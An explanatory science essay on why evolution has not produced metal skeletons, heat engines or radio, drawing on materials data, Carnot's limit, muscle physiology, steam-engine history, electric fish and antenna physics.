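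Metal is denser than bone, so he also compared tubes of the same length, width and weight, with thinner walls for the metal. The stress in a titanium alloy would be about 1.3 times as high as in bone, but the alloy is five times as strong, so its safety margin would be almost four times as large. Steel can store about as much energy as bone elastically, like a spring, and can absorb about 25 times as much in total before it breaks.

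Taylor sees no fundamental reason why an animal could not evolve a metal skeleton. He argues that furnaces have to be hot because atoms move slowly through solid ore, whereas bodies assemble materials molecule by molecule. Bodies also already oxidise and reduce iron. He compares the activation energy for reducing iron (the energy needed to start the reaction), which is 30 to 60 kilojoules per mole, with the roughly 57 kilojoules per mole supplied by ATP, the cell's energy carrier.

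The chemical part of this argument has gaps. Cells switch iron between two kinds of ion, neither of which is metal. Activation energy affects how fast a reaction goes, but it does not show whether the product will last. Electroplating does support Taylor's broader point that metal can form without great heat. The usual replies to Taylor are about weight, repair, growth, corrosion, supply and the fact that bone works well enough.

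#### Weight

The best material by weight depends on the part's shape and how it is loaded. For a rod under a straight pull, it is the material with the highest stiffness divided by density. For a solid rod that has to resist bending and can be as thick as necessary, it is the one with the highest square root of stiffness, divided by density. Light materials do better on this second measure because a rod's stiffness in bending grows with the fourth power of its thickness, while its weight grows only with the square. The table takes the stiffness of steel from Vogel and that of bone from Taylor, and uses typical values for the stiffness of softwood along the grain and for the densities.

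| Material | Stiffness (GPa) | Density (g/cm³) | Stiffness ÷ density | √Stiffness ÷ density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 200 | 7.8 | 26 | 1.8 |
| Bone | 15 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| Wood | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 6.3 |

Under a straight pull, steel is more than three times as stiff as bone for its weight, and somewhat stiffer than wood. In a solid rod that bends, bone is slightly better than steel, and a wooden rod would weigh less than a third as much as a steel one of equal stiffness, so a tree would gain nothing from a solid steel trunk. Taylor's tubes have a fixed width, so the first comparison applies to them and metal does better. Weight is therefore a good argument against metal trunks and twigs, but a weak one against a hollow metal thighbone.

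#### Repair and growth

Bone's great advantage is that it heals. Bone cells can detect cracks a tenth of a millimetre long and repair them within days, and pain stops an animal from using a damaged bone. In a talk, *Things We Can't Learn From Nature*, Taylor (2010) estimated that this lets bone safely carry about 3.5 times as much stress. Animals also tolerate more breakages than engineers do (a factor of 3.2), and bone fibres line up with the load (a factor of 1.5). Multiplied together, these factors let a body use bone at about 17 times the stress that an engineer would allow. Without them, bones would have to be about ten times heavier.

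This explains how a mediocre material can work so well, but metal may not need the same help. Taylor points out in Materials Today that a titanium alloy can withstand repeated stresses more than five times as high as those a bone made of it would experience, so it should not fail from fatigue. He adds that if a metal bone did bend in a fall, it could be bent back. That would take a surgeon, though, so it wouldn't help a wild animal.

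The need to grow is also an objection to metal bones, but hardly to metal teeth. Cells inside bone dissolve it in some places and add to it in others, which would be hard to do with solid metal. Many other hard parts don't need this remodelling. A snail adds new shell at the rim, a crab sheds its shell and makes a larger one, and a chiton replaces its teeth.

#### Corrosion and energy

Shigeta's reply starts with the energy needed to make iron. A rough calculation suggests that the requirement is manageable. Turning iron oxide into iron takes at least 371 kilojoules per mole, or about 6.6 megajoules per kilogram. Ten kilograms of iron, roughly the weight of a human skeleton, would take 66 megajoules, about as much as an adult eats in a week. Even at 10% efficiency, it would take about ten weeks' worth of food, spread over childhood.

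Preserving metallic iron in an animal's body would be harder than supplying the energy to make it. Iron rusts in warm, salty, oxygen-rich fluid, and the animal would have to keep repairing the damage for life, as shigeta also points out. Surgeons avoid the problem by using stainless steel, titanium and cobalt-chromium alloys. These last because chromium and titanium react with oxygen at once, forming a thin, tight layer of oxide that protects the metal underneath. But because they react so readily, they are also difficult to reduce. Chromium's standard potential is about −0.74 volts and titanium's about −1.63, both well below iron's. An animal would therefore have to make the rustproof alloys from metals that are even harder to produce than iron. This seems to be the strongest reply to Taylor.

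#### Supply

Iron is the fourth most common element in the Earth's crust, so ore is not scarce. But the body absorbs iron slowly, because it barely dissolves in water that contains oxygen. An adult human contains about 4 grams and absorbs one or two milligrams a day. At 2 milligrams a day, absorbing ten kilograms would take more than 13,000 years. People absorb so little partly because they need so little, and selection could presumably raise the rate, as it must have done in chitons. A small part would be feasible even at the human rate, since absorbing one gram of iron, enough for a tooth, would take about 500 days.

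#### Bone is good enough

Shigeta's last point is that metal would have to compete with bone and shell that already work. Some of the praise for natural materials is overstated. Shigeta says that spider silk is stronger than steel, for example, but by Vogel's figures the two are equally strong and steel is 20 times as stiff. Even so, selection will remove a new material that is worse than the existing one in its early stages, even if it could later become better.

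According to Taylor, evolution readily changes shapes but rarely changes materials. For about half a billion years, nearly all hard tissues have been fibres stiffened with compounds of calcium or silicon.

Ant jaws, which contain zinc, suggest why selection would favor other materials over metal. Schofield and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which worm jaws softened when researchers removed the zinc and hardened again when they added zinc, manganese or copper. If a little zinc makes a jaw a little harder, selection can increase the amount step by step. A few grains of metal scattered through a tooth might also stiffen it slightly, but so would grains of iron oxide, which take less energy to make and can't rust any further. The large advantages of metal, such as bending without breaking, appear only when the metal forms a continuous piece. Until then, metal would have little advantage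 over iron oxide for selection to act on.

### Smelting outside the body

An animal that smelted outside its body would avoid the heat limit, but it would first have to keep a fire burning. It would also need ore, charcoal and a forced draught at the same time, and if the fire were 100 degrees too cool, it would get only grains of copper stuck in rock. Even a successful smelt would produce only a lump of metal, of little use to an animal that could not shape it.

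People needed the same things but already had most of them for other reasons. They collected green stones for beads, hammered native copper into small objects, and baked pots in hot kilns. They could also retry a failed smelt the next day with more air, and show their neighbours one that worked. Thousands of years passed between the first worked copper and the first smelting, which suggests that the discovery was not easy even with these advantages.

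## Heat engines

Drawing work from heat requires only a hot place and a cold one, although the engines people built also needed a fire, and metal to hold the steam. Hot and cold places are often close together in nature. A deer in winter may be 40 degrees warmer than the surrounding air, and many hot springs lie within a few metres of cool water.

Most engines repeat the same motions, whereas a bursting boiler can turn heat into motion only once. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined a complete cycle of a repeating engine as a series of motions that leaves its materials in exactly the condition they started in.

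### The Carnot limit

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that even a perfect engine can turn only part of its heat into work. If *T*h and *T*c are the temperatures of the hot and cold places in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273), the largest possible fraction is

1 − *T*c/*T*h

The limit follows from two laws. An engine takes in heat *Q*h from the hot place and releases *Q*c to the cold one. Energy is conserved, so the work is *Q*h − *Q*c. Entropy, a measure of how widely energy has spread out, can't decrease overall. The hot place loses entropy *Q*h/*T*h and the cold place gains *Q*c/*T*c, so *Q*c has to be at least *Q*h × *T*c/*T*h. The work is therefore at most *Q*h(1 − *T*c/*T*h).

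An engine running between a human body at 37 °C (310 K) and air at 17 °C (290 K) could therefore turn at most 1 − 290/310, or about 6 per cent, of the heat into work. Real engines do worse. *The Second Law* explains that an engine can reach the limit only if every step is gentle enough to run backwards, and such an engine would take infinitely long to finish a stroke.

### Why muscle can't be a heat engine

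Muscles and steam engines both burn fuel and give off heat, and nineteenth-century physiologists compared them. Schenck's obituary of the German physiologist Adolf Fick, *Zum Andenken an A. Fick*, describes how Fick came to reject the comparison after conversations with the physicist Rudolf Clausius. A working muscle is hardly warmer than its surroundings. Fick calculated that a heat engine with so small a temperature difference could turn at most 1 per cent of its energy into work, whereas muscle converts 25 per cent or more. He later measured muscle's efficiency by having frog muscles fling weighted levers while a paper-thin thermometer recorded their heat. He usually got 20 to 25 per cent, and at most 30.

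If muscle were a heat engine with an efficiency of 25 per cent and a cold side at 37 °C, then by Carnot's formula its hot side would have to be at 310/0.75 = 413 K, or 140 °C, which would destroy the muscle.

Another physiologist, Engelmann, objected that only the parts where the burning happens need to be hot. Fick accepted this but calculated that, since the muscle as a whole warms so little, the hot parts could make up only about a ten-thousandth of it and would have to be 114 °C hotter than the rest. These specks would do all the pulling, and the rest of the muscle would be dead weight. Fick concluded that muscle turns chemical energy directly into a pull, without first turning it into heat.

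Later work supported Fick. Sportscience's *Archibald Vivian Hill (1886-1977)* reports that one twitch warms a frog muscle by no more than 0.003 °C, a difference that would limit a heat engine to an efficiency of 0.001 per cent. Fick had also proposed that the chemical process takes place as the muscle shortens. Many physiologists instead thought of an active muscle as a stretched spring, with its energy already stored. According to Barclay (2022), in *A century of exercise physiology*, Wallace Fenn found in 1923 that a muscle gives off more heat when it does work than when it pulls without shortening, contrary to the spring model. Hill confirmed this in 1938, and in 1999 researchers measured the matching rise in ATP use. Protein molecules in the muscle produce the pull by changing shape as they split ATP, all at one temperature.

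### How fast heat leaks away

A more basic difficulty with Engelmann's hot specks is that heat leaks out of small objects extremely fast. The time heat takes to spread through tissue is roughly the distance squared divided by the tissue's thermal diffusivity, which is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ square metres per second.

The power needed to maintain a temperature difference follows a similar rule. Heat flows through a cube of tissue of side *L* at *kL* watts per degree of difference, where *k*, the tissue's thermal conductivity, is about 0.5 watts per metre per degree. The cube's mass grows with *L*³, so the power needed per kilogram is proportional to 1/*L*². The table gives rough values for tissue without blood flow.

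| Distance across the tissue | Time for heat to spread across it | Power to keep one side 1 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 micrometres (a cell) | 0.7 milliseconds | 5 million W/kg |
| 1 centimetre | 12 minutes | 5 W/kg |
| 1 metre | 12 weeks | 0.0005 W/kg |

A resting human produces a little over 1 watt of heat per kilogram. A cell would need to produce more than four million times that to keep one side one degree warmer than the other, and the Carnot limit for a heat engine using that difference is only 0.3 per cent. A temperature difference would be even harder to maintain inside a single enzyme, because heat crosses 10 nanometres in less than a billionth of a second. *The New Unified Theory of ATP Synthesis/Hydrolysis and Muscle Contraction*, which mainly argues for its own theory, makes the same point about molecular machines in general.

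Heat leakage thus explains why no cell contains a heat engine with a hot end and a cold end, but not why large animals such as cows lack one. A large animal can keep its core much warmer than its skin with the heat it already produces, even though its blood carries heat outwards far faster than one would expect from the table.

### From a spinning toy to the power station

Hero of Alexandria, writing in the first century AD, described a hollow ball that spun as steam escaped from two bent nozzles. It was a heat engine, but it did not power any other machine. In 1712, Thomas Newcomen built the first engine to do steady commercial work on a large scale, pumping water out of a coal mine near Dudley in England.

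Newcomen's engine let steam into a cylinder beneath a piston, then sprayed in cold water. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, so atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, and a rocking beam pulled up the pump rod. With steam at 100 °C and water at about 20 °C, the Carnot limit was 21 per cent, but the engine achieved only about 0.5 per cent. The spray cooled the metal cylinder on every stroke, and much of the next charge of steam went into reheating it.

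James Watt came across this problem in the 1760s, when he repaired a small model of a Newcomen engine at the University of Glasgow. The model used far more steam for its size than a full-sized engine and ran for only a few strokes at a time. A small cylinder wastes a larger share of its steam on warming metal, for the same reason that a narrow tube puts out a flame. Watt solved this by condensing the steam in a separate vessel and keeping the cylinder hot, which cut the coal needed by about two thirds and raised efficiency to 2 or 3 per cent. One of his engines, built in 1788, drove 43 metal-polishing machines for 70 years, according to *Exploring the Science and History of Thermodynamics* (Lienhard, 2006).

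Most of the later gains came from hotter steam and gas, which raise the Carnot limit. *The Second Law* puts the efficiency of a good modern steam engine at perhaps 40 per cent. The best power stations now pass 60 per cent by using a combined cycle. They burn gas in a turbine at around 1,500 °C, then use the hot exhaust to boil water for a steam turbine.

### Why a bad engine paid at a coal mine

Newcomen's engine wasted more than 99 per cent of its fuel, yet mine owners bought it. A kilogram of coal releases about 30 megajoules when it burns. Half a per cent of that is 150 kilojoules, enough to lift 300 kilograms of water out of a mine 50 metres deep. Coal mines had fuel on site, and much of it was small coal that nobody wanted to buy. The alternative was horses, which needed fodder and stables. The Dudley engine delivered about 5.5 horsepower day and night, as much work as some sixteen horses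 on eight-hour shifts.

How efficient an engine must be to be worth using depends on the price of its fuel and on the alternatives. Once steam engines were profitable at coal mines, engineers had a reason to improve them, and more efficient engines could then be profitable elsewhere. Many of Watt's early customers owned metal mines in Cornwall, where coal had to come by sea.

An animal that ran a heat engine on food would have no equivalent of free coal. Muscle turns about 25 per cent of food energy into work, so an engine with Newcomen's efficiency would need 50 times as much food as muscle to do the same work.

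A warm-blooded animal, however, gives off waste heat all the time, and an engine running on it would need no extra fuel. A resting person gives off about 80 watts of heat. If all of it passed through a perfect engine on its way to air at 17 °C, the engine would produce about 5 watts of work. But Newcomen's engine reached only about a fortieth of its Carnot limit, and an early bodily engine that reached the same fraction would deliver an eighth of a watt. Muscle can do that much work on about 2.5 grams of sugar a day, so that is all the engine would save. Roughly 400 grams of ordinary living tissue would use that much energy just to stay alive, so the engine would have to be very light, or much more efficient than Newcomen's, before selection could favour it.

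### The bombardier beetle

The nearest thing to a heat engine in any known animal is probably the defensive gland of the bombardier beetle. Heiko Vogel, Rügen and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Molecular basis of the explosive defence response in the bombardier beetle*. The beetle stores a solution of about 25 per cent hydrogen peroxide and 10 per cent hydroquinones in a reservoir at the rear of its body. When something attacks it, muscles squeeze the solution through a one-way valve into a stiff-walled chamber, where enzymes set off a violent reaction that produces oxygen, water, irritating chemicals called benzoquinones, and a great deal of heat. The pressure closes off the reservoir and drives the liquid out in rapid pulses, at up to 100 °C and 10 metres per second.

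Very little of the heat becomes motion. A kilogram of the mixture holds about 0.9 moles of hydroquinone, which release about 185 kilojoules at the team's figure of 48.5 kilocalories per mole. The leftover peroxide also breaks down, adding about 600 kilojoules. A kilogram moving at 10 metres per second carries 50 joules. That is about 0.006 per cent of the total heat, which makes Newcomen's engine about 80 times as efficient.

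The gland nevertheless meets most of the definition of a heat engine. Hot steam and gas expand and push liquid out into cooler air, then the chamber refills and fires again. The liquid does not return to its starting condition, but neither does the petrol in a car. Some of the push comes from the oxygen that the reaction produces and would exist even if the mixture stayed cool, so the gland is only partly a heat engine. Still, Steven Vogel's statement that only humans make thermal engines is true only of engines that drive something, such as a limb or a wheel, whereas the beetle's gland only sprays poison.

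Such a small engine can work only because each pulse is over in a few thousandths of a second, whereas heat takes about two seconds to cross half a millimetre of tissue. The chamber's lining of cuticle, the material of the beetle's outer shell, also protects the cells behind it.

Selection could produce this device because the earlier stages were useful. According to *Pygidial Glands in Carabidae, an Overview of Morphology and Chemical Secretion*, the ancestors of these beetles probably let an irritating fluid ooze over their hind ends, as many ground beetles still do. In other species, stronger muscles squirt the fluid at an attacker. The explosive discharge evolved separately in two branches of the family, and one close relative, *Metrius contractus*, still oozes. A slightly warmer or faster spray would have been slightly better at driving off a frog or an ant, so no intermediate stage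 had to be a disadvantage. But selection favoured these changes because they improved defence, and a beetle that already has legs gains nothing from connecting the gland to a moving part. Hot sprays are known in only this one family of beetles, according to *Anti-predator defences of a bombardier beetle*.

### Seeds that move with the humidity

Some plants use the daily change between damp and dry air to move their seeds or spores. The seed of the stork's-bill, a common wild flower, has a long tail that coils as it dries and straightens when it gets wet, and the twisting drills the seed into the soil. The tail is dead tissue and needs no food. Horsetail spores have four ribbon-like arms that curl and uncurl in the same way, pushing the spores along the ground.

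These movements satisfy Thomson's condition better than the beetle does, because the tail returns to its original shape each day. But the seed alone is not a heat engine, because its tail runs on a difference in moisture rather than temperature and would coil just as well if the air dried without warming. The sun usually causes the drying, so the atmosphere and the seed together could count as a heat engine. Even then, water passing from air at 90 per cent humidity to air at 45 per cent can do work equal to at most 4 per cent of the heat that evaporates it.

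### Is a leaf a heat engine?

Physicists sometimes describe photosynthesis as a heat engine that runs between the Sun and the Earth. *The efficiency of molecular motors* (2013) applies Carnot's formula to solar cells in this way. With the Sun's surface at about 5,800 K and the Earth's at about 300 K, the efficiency limit is above 90 per cent, and the same reasoning works for leaves.

The description is useful for calculating the most that sunlight could do, but it explains little about how a leaf works. Chlorophyll absorbs light and passes on an excited electron, and the cell captures part of the energy chemically before it can turn into heat. Energy that becomes heat is lost to the plant. No part of the leaf is hot, and plants grow well under LED lamps that are barely warm to the touch. One can assign the lamp's light a high temperature in the formula, but no hot object is heating the leaf.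 Photosynthesis also produces sugar rather than mechanical work. For both reasons, it doesn't meet the definition of a heat engine used here. Crops typically store only 1 or 2 per cent of the energy in the sunlight that falls on them, so the Carnot limit isn't what limits their efficiency.

### Muller's hot springs

The biochemist Anthonie Muller has proposed that the earliest living things got their energy from heat. Water in hot springs rises as it warms and sinks as it cools, and it would have carried primitive cells repeatedly between hot and cold. In *Thermosynthesis as Energy source for the RNA World*, Muller suggests that a single protein, the ancestor of part of today's ATP synthase, used these temperature changes to make ATP.

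In the modern enzyme, ATP forms in a dry pocket of the protein without any input of energy. Releasing it takes energy, and the enzyme does this by rotating. Muller's proposal builds on this, but his protein releases the ATP by unfolding when the water gets hot, then folds up again when it cools, so the cycle can repeat. He estimates the yield from the heat that the unfolding absorbs, about 660 kilojoules per mole at 330 K. The protein unfolds at a temperature about 7.5 degrees higher when it holds ATP than when it is empty, so the most work available is 660 × 7.5/330, or 15 kilojoules per mole.

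Such a protein would be a heat engine because it takes in heat at a higher temperature, releases heat at a lower one, and returns to its starting state each cycle. It also avoids the problem of heat leakage, because the temperature changes over time rather than across the cell. Fast leakage even helps, since it brings a tiny cell to the temperature of the surrounding water within milliseconds.

The process would have supplied little energy and worked slowly. Muller considers 15 kilojoules enough for the bonds early life needed, but it is only about a quarter of what ATP supplies in a modern cell. Each protein would also make just one molecule per trip around the spring. If a trip took a minute, today's enzyme would be thousands of times faster, since it makes around a hundred molecules a second. Muller thinks photosynthesis later replaced the process, and any organism that could live on light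 or food would have had little use for it.

The evidence so far is thin. Muller cites the way ATP synthase works today and the many seeds and spores that need a change of temperature to germinate, but both have other possible explanations. He also mentions an experiment in which chemists copied DNA in a convecting liquid. This showed that convection can drive a cycle of molecular reactions, but the energy for building the DNA came from its chemical ingredients. He accepts that only experiments can settle how the first such proteins arose. *A search for thermosynthesis* describes an attempt by Michael Kaufmann to detect ATP from a heated and cooled bacterial protein, and a search for signs that starving bacteria benefit from temperature cycles. Biologists have not yet found an organism that lives this way. A sequel, *Emergence of Animals from Heat Engines. Part 1. Before the Snowball Earths*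 (2008), extends the idea to flagella that worked across a temperature gradient, which is even more speculative.

### Muscle against engine

Steven Vogel claims that engines are more efficient than muscle and produce more power for their weight. This is true of many modern engines, but they took nearly two centuries to reach that point. According to a Victorian magazine article on Dickens Journals Online, a mountaineer can turn as much as a fifth of the heat value of his food into work, so the body does "much more than the steam-engine". That comparison was correct at the time. Rudolf Diesel's engine of 1897, which was about 26 per cent efficient, was among the first to match muscle.

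Engines' power-to-weight ratio followed a similar course. Muscle can deliver roughly 200 watts per kilogram in short bursts. Newcomen's engine weighed many tonnes and produced about 4 kilowatts, or less than 1 watt per kilogram. A modern car engine produces several hundred watts per kilogram, and a jet engine several thousand. Efficient engines do not always have a high power-to-weight ratio. The largest ship diesels are about 50 per cent efficient, but one that delivers 80 megawatts weighs 2,300 tonnes, so it produces only about 35 watts per kilogram. The engine figures exclude the fuel tank and radiator, and the muscle figure excludes the heart, lungs and gut.

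The comparison between engines and muscle depends most on size. The smallest engines for model aeroplanes weigh about 15 grams. They produce more power for their weight than muscle does, but they turn only a few per cent of their fuel energy into work, partly because so much heat escapes through the cylinder walls. In a space less than a few millimetres across, an ordinary fuel flame would go out. Muscle has no such minimum size, because it consists of vast numbers of molecular motors that work the same way in a mite as in a whale. Engines can therefore outperform muscle in both power for weight and efficiency only when they are much larger than an insect, and the first animals with muscles were probably small. By the time animals grew large enough for a good heat engine, they already had muscle, which is about 25 per cent efficient.

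Living tissue is too cool to run an efficient heat engine, even in a large animal. A perfect engine running between 122 °C, the highest temperature at which microbes are known to grow, and seawater at 2 °C would be limited to 30 per cent efficiency, and a real one might reach half that. Engines are more efficient than muscle because they run hundreds of degrees hotter, so an animal would have to build one from nonliving material and find a fire to heat it.

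## Radio

Biologists know of no organism that communicates by radio, even though many animals signal with light, which is the same kind of wave at a much higher frequency, and some fish signal with electric fields. An animal that used radio would not need fire, a furnace or a temperature above that of its own body. *Why has evolution failed to utilise radio transmission & reception?*, a physics forum discussion, includes this point in reply to a comparison of radio with engines and rockets.

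### How a transmitter and a receiver work

A transmitter pushes electric charge back and forth along a wire or rod, the antenna, which creates changing electric and magnetic fields around it. Close to the antenna, in the near field, most of the energy flows out and back again in every cycle. The electric part of the near field weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth. Some of the energy keeps travelling outwards as a radio wave, the far field. The wave's strength is inversely proportional to distance, so doubling the distance only halves it.

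The wave becomes the stronger of the two at a distance of about *λ*/2π, where *λ* is the wavelength. The wavelength is the speed of light, 300,000 kilometres per second, divided by the frequency. An FM station at 100 megahertz (100 million cycles a second) has a wavelength of 3 metres, so its wave becomes the stronger within half a metre of the antenna.

To carry speech, the transmitter varies the strength or frequency of the wave in step with the voice. Scientific American's *The World's Smallest Radio* lists four parts of a basic receiver. The passing wave drives a small current in the antenna, a tuner picks out one frequency, and an amplifier strengthens the signal with power from a battery. A demodulator then separates the slow variations of the voice from the much faster oscillations of the wave. Early crystal sets had no amplifier and ran on the energy of the wave.

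### From Maxwell to Marconi

In 1865 the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell published a theory that joined electricity and magnetism. It implied that electric and magnetic fields could travel together as a wave. Maxwell used laboratory measurements of electricity to calculate the wave's speed as about 310,000 kilometres per second, close to the measured speed of light. He concluded that light was such a wave, but his equations allowed waves of any frequency.

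Heinrich Hertz produced waves of much lower frequency in Karlsruhe, Germany, in 1887 and 1888. His transmitter charged two metal rods until a spark jumped between them, and the charge then surged back and forth tens of millions of times a second. His receiver was a loop of wire with a tiny gap, where faint sparks appeared as the waves arrived. He reflected the waves off a zinc sheet, moved the loop to find where the sparks were strongest, and worked out that the waves were several metres long.

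Guglielmo Marconi turned Hertz's experiment into a way to communicate. In 1894 he used a radio wave to ring a bell 30 feet away, which Scientific American calls the first wireless transmission, although Hertz's waves had already crossed a room. Receivers of the time often contained a tube of loose metal filings, which clung together when a wave arrived and let current from a battery flow through to ring the bell. In December 1901 Marconi reported receiving a signal in Newfoundland from Cornwall, about 3,500 kilometres away, though some historians doubt he could have heard it.

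Hertz's transmitter would have been useless to him without a receiver. He built both for the same experiment because he knew from Maxwell's theory what to look for.

### The speed of nerves and electric organs

Nerve and muscle cells signal by letting charged atoms flow through their membranes. They need about a thousandth of a second to recover after each signal, which limits them to about 1 kilohertz (1,000 cycles a second). A radio wave at that frequency is 300 kilometres long in air.

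The fastest known electrical signals come from weakly electric fish, which live in dark or muddy rivers in Africa and tropical America. They surround themselves with an electric field, sense how nearby objects distort it, and use it to communicate. In most of them, the field comes from stacks of modified muscle cells called electrocytes, which fire together so that their voltages add up. *How Animals Communicate* shows the voltage across a cell of the electric eel, a much more powerful relative, changing by about 140 millivolts. The eel's 600-volt shock would take about 4,300 such cells in series.

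One family, the ghost knifefishes, uses nerve fibres instead of muscle cells and reaches higher frequencies. Stoddard's *Electric Signals & Electric Fish* gives its discharge rates as 500 to 2,000 a second. Shifman, Longtin and Lewis (2015) modelled the organ of a species whose field oscillates about 1,000 times a second in *Ultrafast traveling wave dominates the electric organ discharge of Apteronotus leptorhynchus*. Some fish produce pulses as short as a tenth of a millisecond, which contain frequencies up to roughly 10 kilohertz, but even at that frequency the waves are 30 kilometres long.

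An electric fish could in principle reach a higher frequency if groups of cells fired in turn. According to *How Animals Communicate*, no species is known to do this, probably because each group would produce less current and the signal would not reach as far. Sound can reach higher frequencies because a membrane can vibrate far faster than the nerves that control it can fire. *Why the brown ghost chirps at night* reports that bats call at up to 200 kilohertz, about a hundred times the highest rate in electric fish.

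At 1 kilohertz the near field extends almost 50 kilometres in air, so a fish and its neighbours are always deep inside it. Stoddard therefore describes the fish's field as electrostatic, like that of a battery dropped in the water, rather than as a wave. *How Animals Communicate* cites estimates of the field's reach from 25 centimetres to 3 metres, and in behavioural tests, fish of one African species stopped reacting to each other's pulses at about 30 centimetres. Fish sense objects over a shorter range, about half a body length according to Stoddard and one body length according to *Spatial Acuity and Prey Detection in Weakly Electric Fish*.

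### An antenna the size of an animal

How well an antenna turns current into waves depends on its length compared with the wavelength. Engineers express this as a radiation resistance, *R*. An antenna that carries an oscillating current with a peak of *I* amperes radiates ½*I*²*R* watts. For a straight antenna of length *L*, much shorter than the wave,

*R* = 20π²(*L*/*λ*)²

For a 10-centimetre animal at 1 kilohertz, *L*/*λ* is one three-millionth, and *R* is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ ohms. A strip of flesh 10 centimetres long and 1 square centimetre in cross-section has an ordinary resistance of a few thousand ohms. Only about one part in 100 trillion of the power would therefore leave as radio waves, and the rest would warm the flesh.

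A bigger, more powerful fish would hardly do better. An electric eel can deliver 2 amperes at 600 volts, or 1,200 watts. Ignoring the effects of the water, the formula gives about 18 billionths of a watt of radio waves for a two-metre eel that could keep that current oscillating at 1 kilohertz.

The same 10-centimetre animal could radiate well at about 1.5 gigahertz (1.5 billion cycles a second), because its body is half as long as the 20-centimetre wave. The short-antenna formula doesn't apply to an antenna half a wavelength long, which has a radiation resistance of about 73 ohms. Even with the resistance of flesh, roughly a tenth of the power might leave as radio.

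An animal would not need a metal antenna, because salt water conducts well enough. In 2016 Mitsubishi Electric demonstrated an antenna made from a jet of seawater that could receive television broadcasts. But animals have no way to move charge back and forth 1.5 billion times a second, which is nearly a million times faster than any electric fish does it. Engineers use transistors or vacuum tubes for this, and cells have no equivalent.

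Chemistry doesn't supply the right frequencies either. Fireflies and many deep-sea animals make light at around 500 trillion cycles a second, as electrons drop to a lower energy within a molecule. Moving ions produce signals of up to a few kilohertz. The frequencies at which a small animal could radiate well lie between the two, and one participant in the physics forum says he knows of no chemical reaction that emits in the radio range.

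### Radio under water

Seawater conducts electricity, so a radio wave loses energy by driving currents through it. The field falls to 37 per cent of its strength over a distance, the penetration depth, of about

*δ* = 503/√(*σf*) metres

where *f* is the frequency in hertz and *σ* is the conductivity, about 4 siemens per metre in seawater. At 1 kilohertz the depth is 8 metres, and at 1 megahertz it is 25 centimetres. A 1-megahertz wave that travelled 2.5 metres through the sea would have lost all but about one part in 500 million of its power. The table also gives the values for higher frequencies, with a fuller formula for the last row.

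| Frequency | Wavelength in air | Radiation resistance of a 10 cm antenna | Penetration depth in seawater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz | 300 km | 0.00000000002 ohms | 8 m |
| 1 MHz | 300 m | 0.00002 ohms | 25 cm |
| 100 MHz | 3 m | 0.2 ohms | 2.5 cm |
| 1.5 GHz | 20 cm | 73 ohms | about 1 cm |

A marine animal would thus be unable to transmit the radio frequencies that travel through water. Navies have a similar problem when they send messages to submarines. For years the United States Navy sent them at 76 hertz from antenna cables tens of kilometres long. The system used more than two megawatts of electricity to radiate only a few watts.

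Fresh water weakens radio waves less than seawater does. *How Animals Communicate* describes a laboratory tank whose water conducted about 150 times less well than the sea. In that water, a 1-megahertz wave would have a penetration depth of about 3 metres. This is similar to the best estimates of the range of electric fish's signals, so radio would give a river fish little extra range.

Life was mostly in the sea for its first few billion years, so water can explain the absence of radio in that period. But insects, reptiles and birds have lived in air for hundreds of millions of years, so their lack of radio needs another explanation.

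### Detecting a weak wave

Light and radio both deliver energy in packets called photons, and a photon's energy is proportional to its frequency. At body temperature, random thermal motion has a typical energy of about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule. A photon of green light carries about 90 times that much, enough to change the shape of a pigment molecule in the eye. A radio photon at 100 megahertz carries 65,000 times less than the thermal energy, and one at 1 megahertz carries 6.5 million times less. Another participant in the physics forum concludes that no chemical receptor for radio is possible.

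This rules out a receptor that works like the ones in eyes, but a radio set doesn't detect photons one at a time. A radio wave contains so many photons that it acts as a smooth electric field, pushing all the charges in the antenna the same way at once. Some animals can sense electric fields. Sharks and rays do so with jelly-filled canals in the skin, and according to Sisneros, Tricas and Luer (1998), they can detect 5 billionths of a volt per centimetre, about a thousand times weaker than the field of a usable AM broadcast. Stoddard gives a much higher threshold of a few millionths of a volt per centimetre, which is still close to the broadcast's strength.

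Sharks can't pick up an AM station because their electroreceptors are too slow. Stoddard writes that receptors of this type respond to frequencies between 1 and 100 hertz, whereas an AM station broadcasts at around a million hertz. The field reverses long before the receptor can react, so its pushes in opposite directions cancel out.

#### The compass of robins

European robins find their direction partly from the Earth's magnetic field, and radio waves can disturb this sense. *Can Low-Level Exposure to Radiofrequency Fields Effect Cognitive Behaviour in Laboratory Animals?* describes how Engels and colleagues tested robins in a city, using funnel-shaped cages lined with paper that recorded their scratches. The birds failed to head north, as robins normally do in spring. They did head north when the researchers installed earthed aluminium screens, which blocked most of the radio noise between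 about 50 kilohertz and 5 megahertz. Artificial radio noise inside the screens disoriented them again.

Many biologists suspect that a bird's magnetic compass depends on a protein in its eye. Blue light moves an electron within the protein, leaving two unpaired electrons. Each has a property called spin, which makes it act as a tiny magnet. The Earth's magnetic field affects how the two spins change relative to each other, which alters the products of a chemical reaction. A radio wave of the right frequency can disturb the spins even though its photons carry little energy, because light has already supplied the energy for the reaction and heat affects the spins only weakly.

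Experiments at other frequencies broadly fit this theory. *Broadband 75–85 MHz radiofrequency fields disrupt magnetic compass orientation in night-migratory songbirds* found the same disorientation in blackcaps and concludes that noise from about 400 kilohertz to 80 megahertz causes it. The theory predicts that the effect disappears above about 220 megahertz, according to *Upper bound for broadband radiofrequency field disruption of magnetic compass orientation*.

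Laboratories disagree about whether a single radio frequency can disrupt a bird's magnetic compass. Researchers in Frankfurt had reported that a narrow signal at 1.315 megahertz disoriented robins. *Weak Broadband Electromagnetic Fields are More Disruptive to Magnetic Compass Orientation* reports that 16 robins in Oldenburg kept a significant common heading under such a signal but lost it under broadband noise. Their headings under the single frequency were not quite what the researchers expected, so the test does not fully settle the question.

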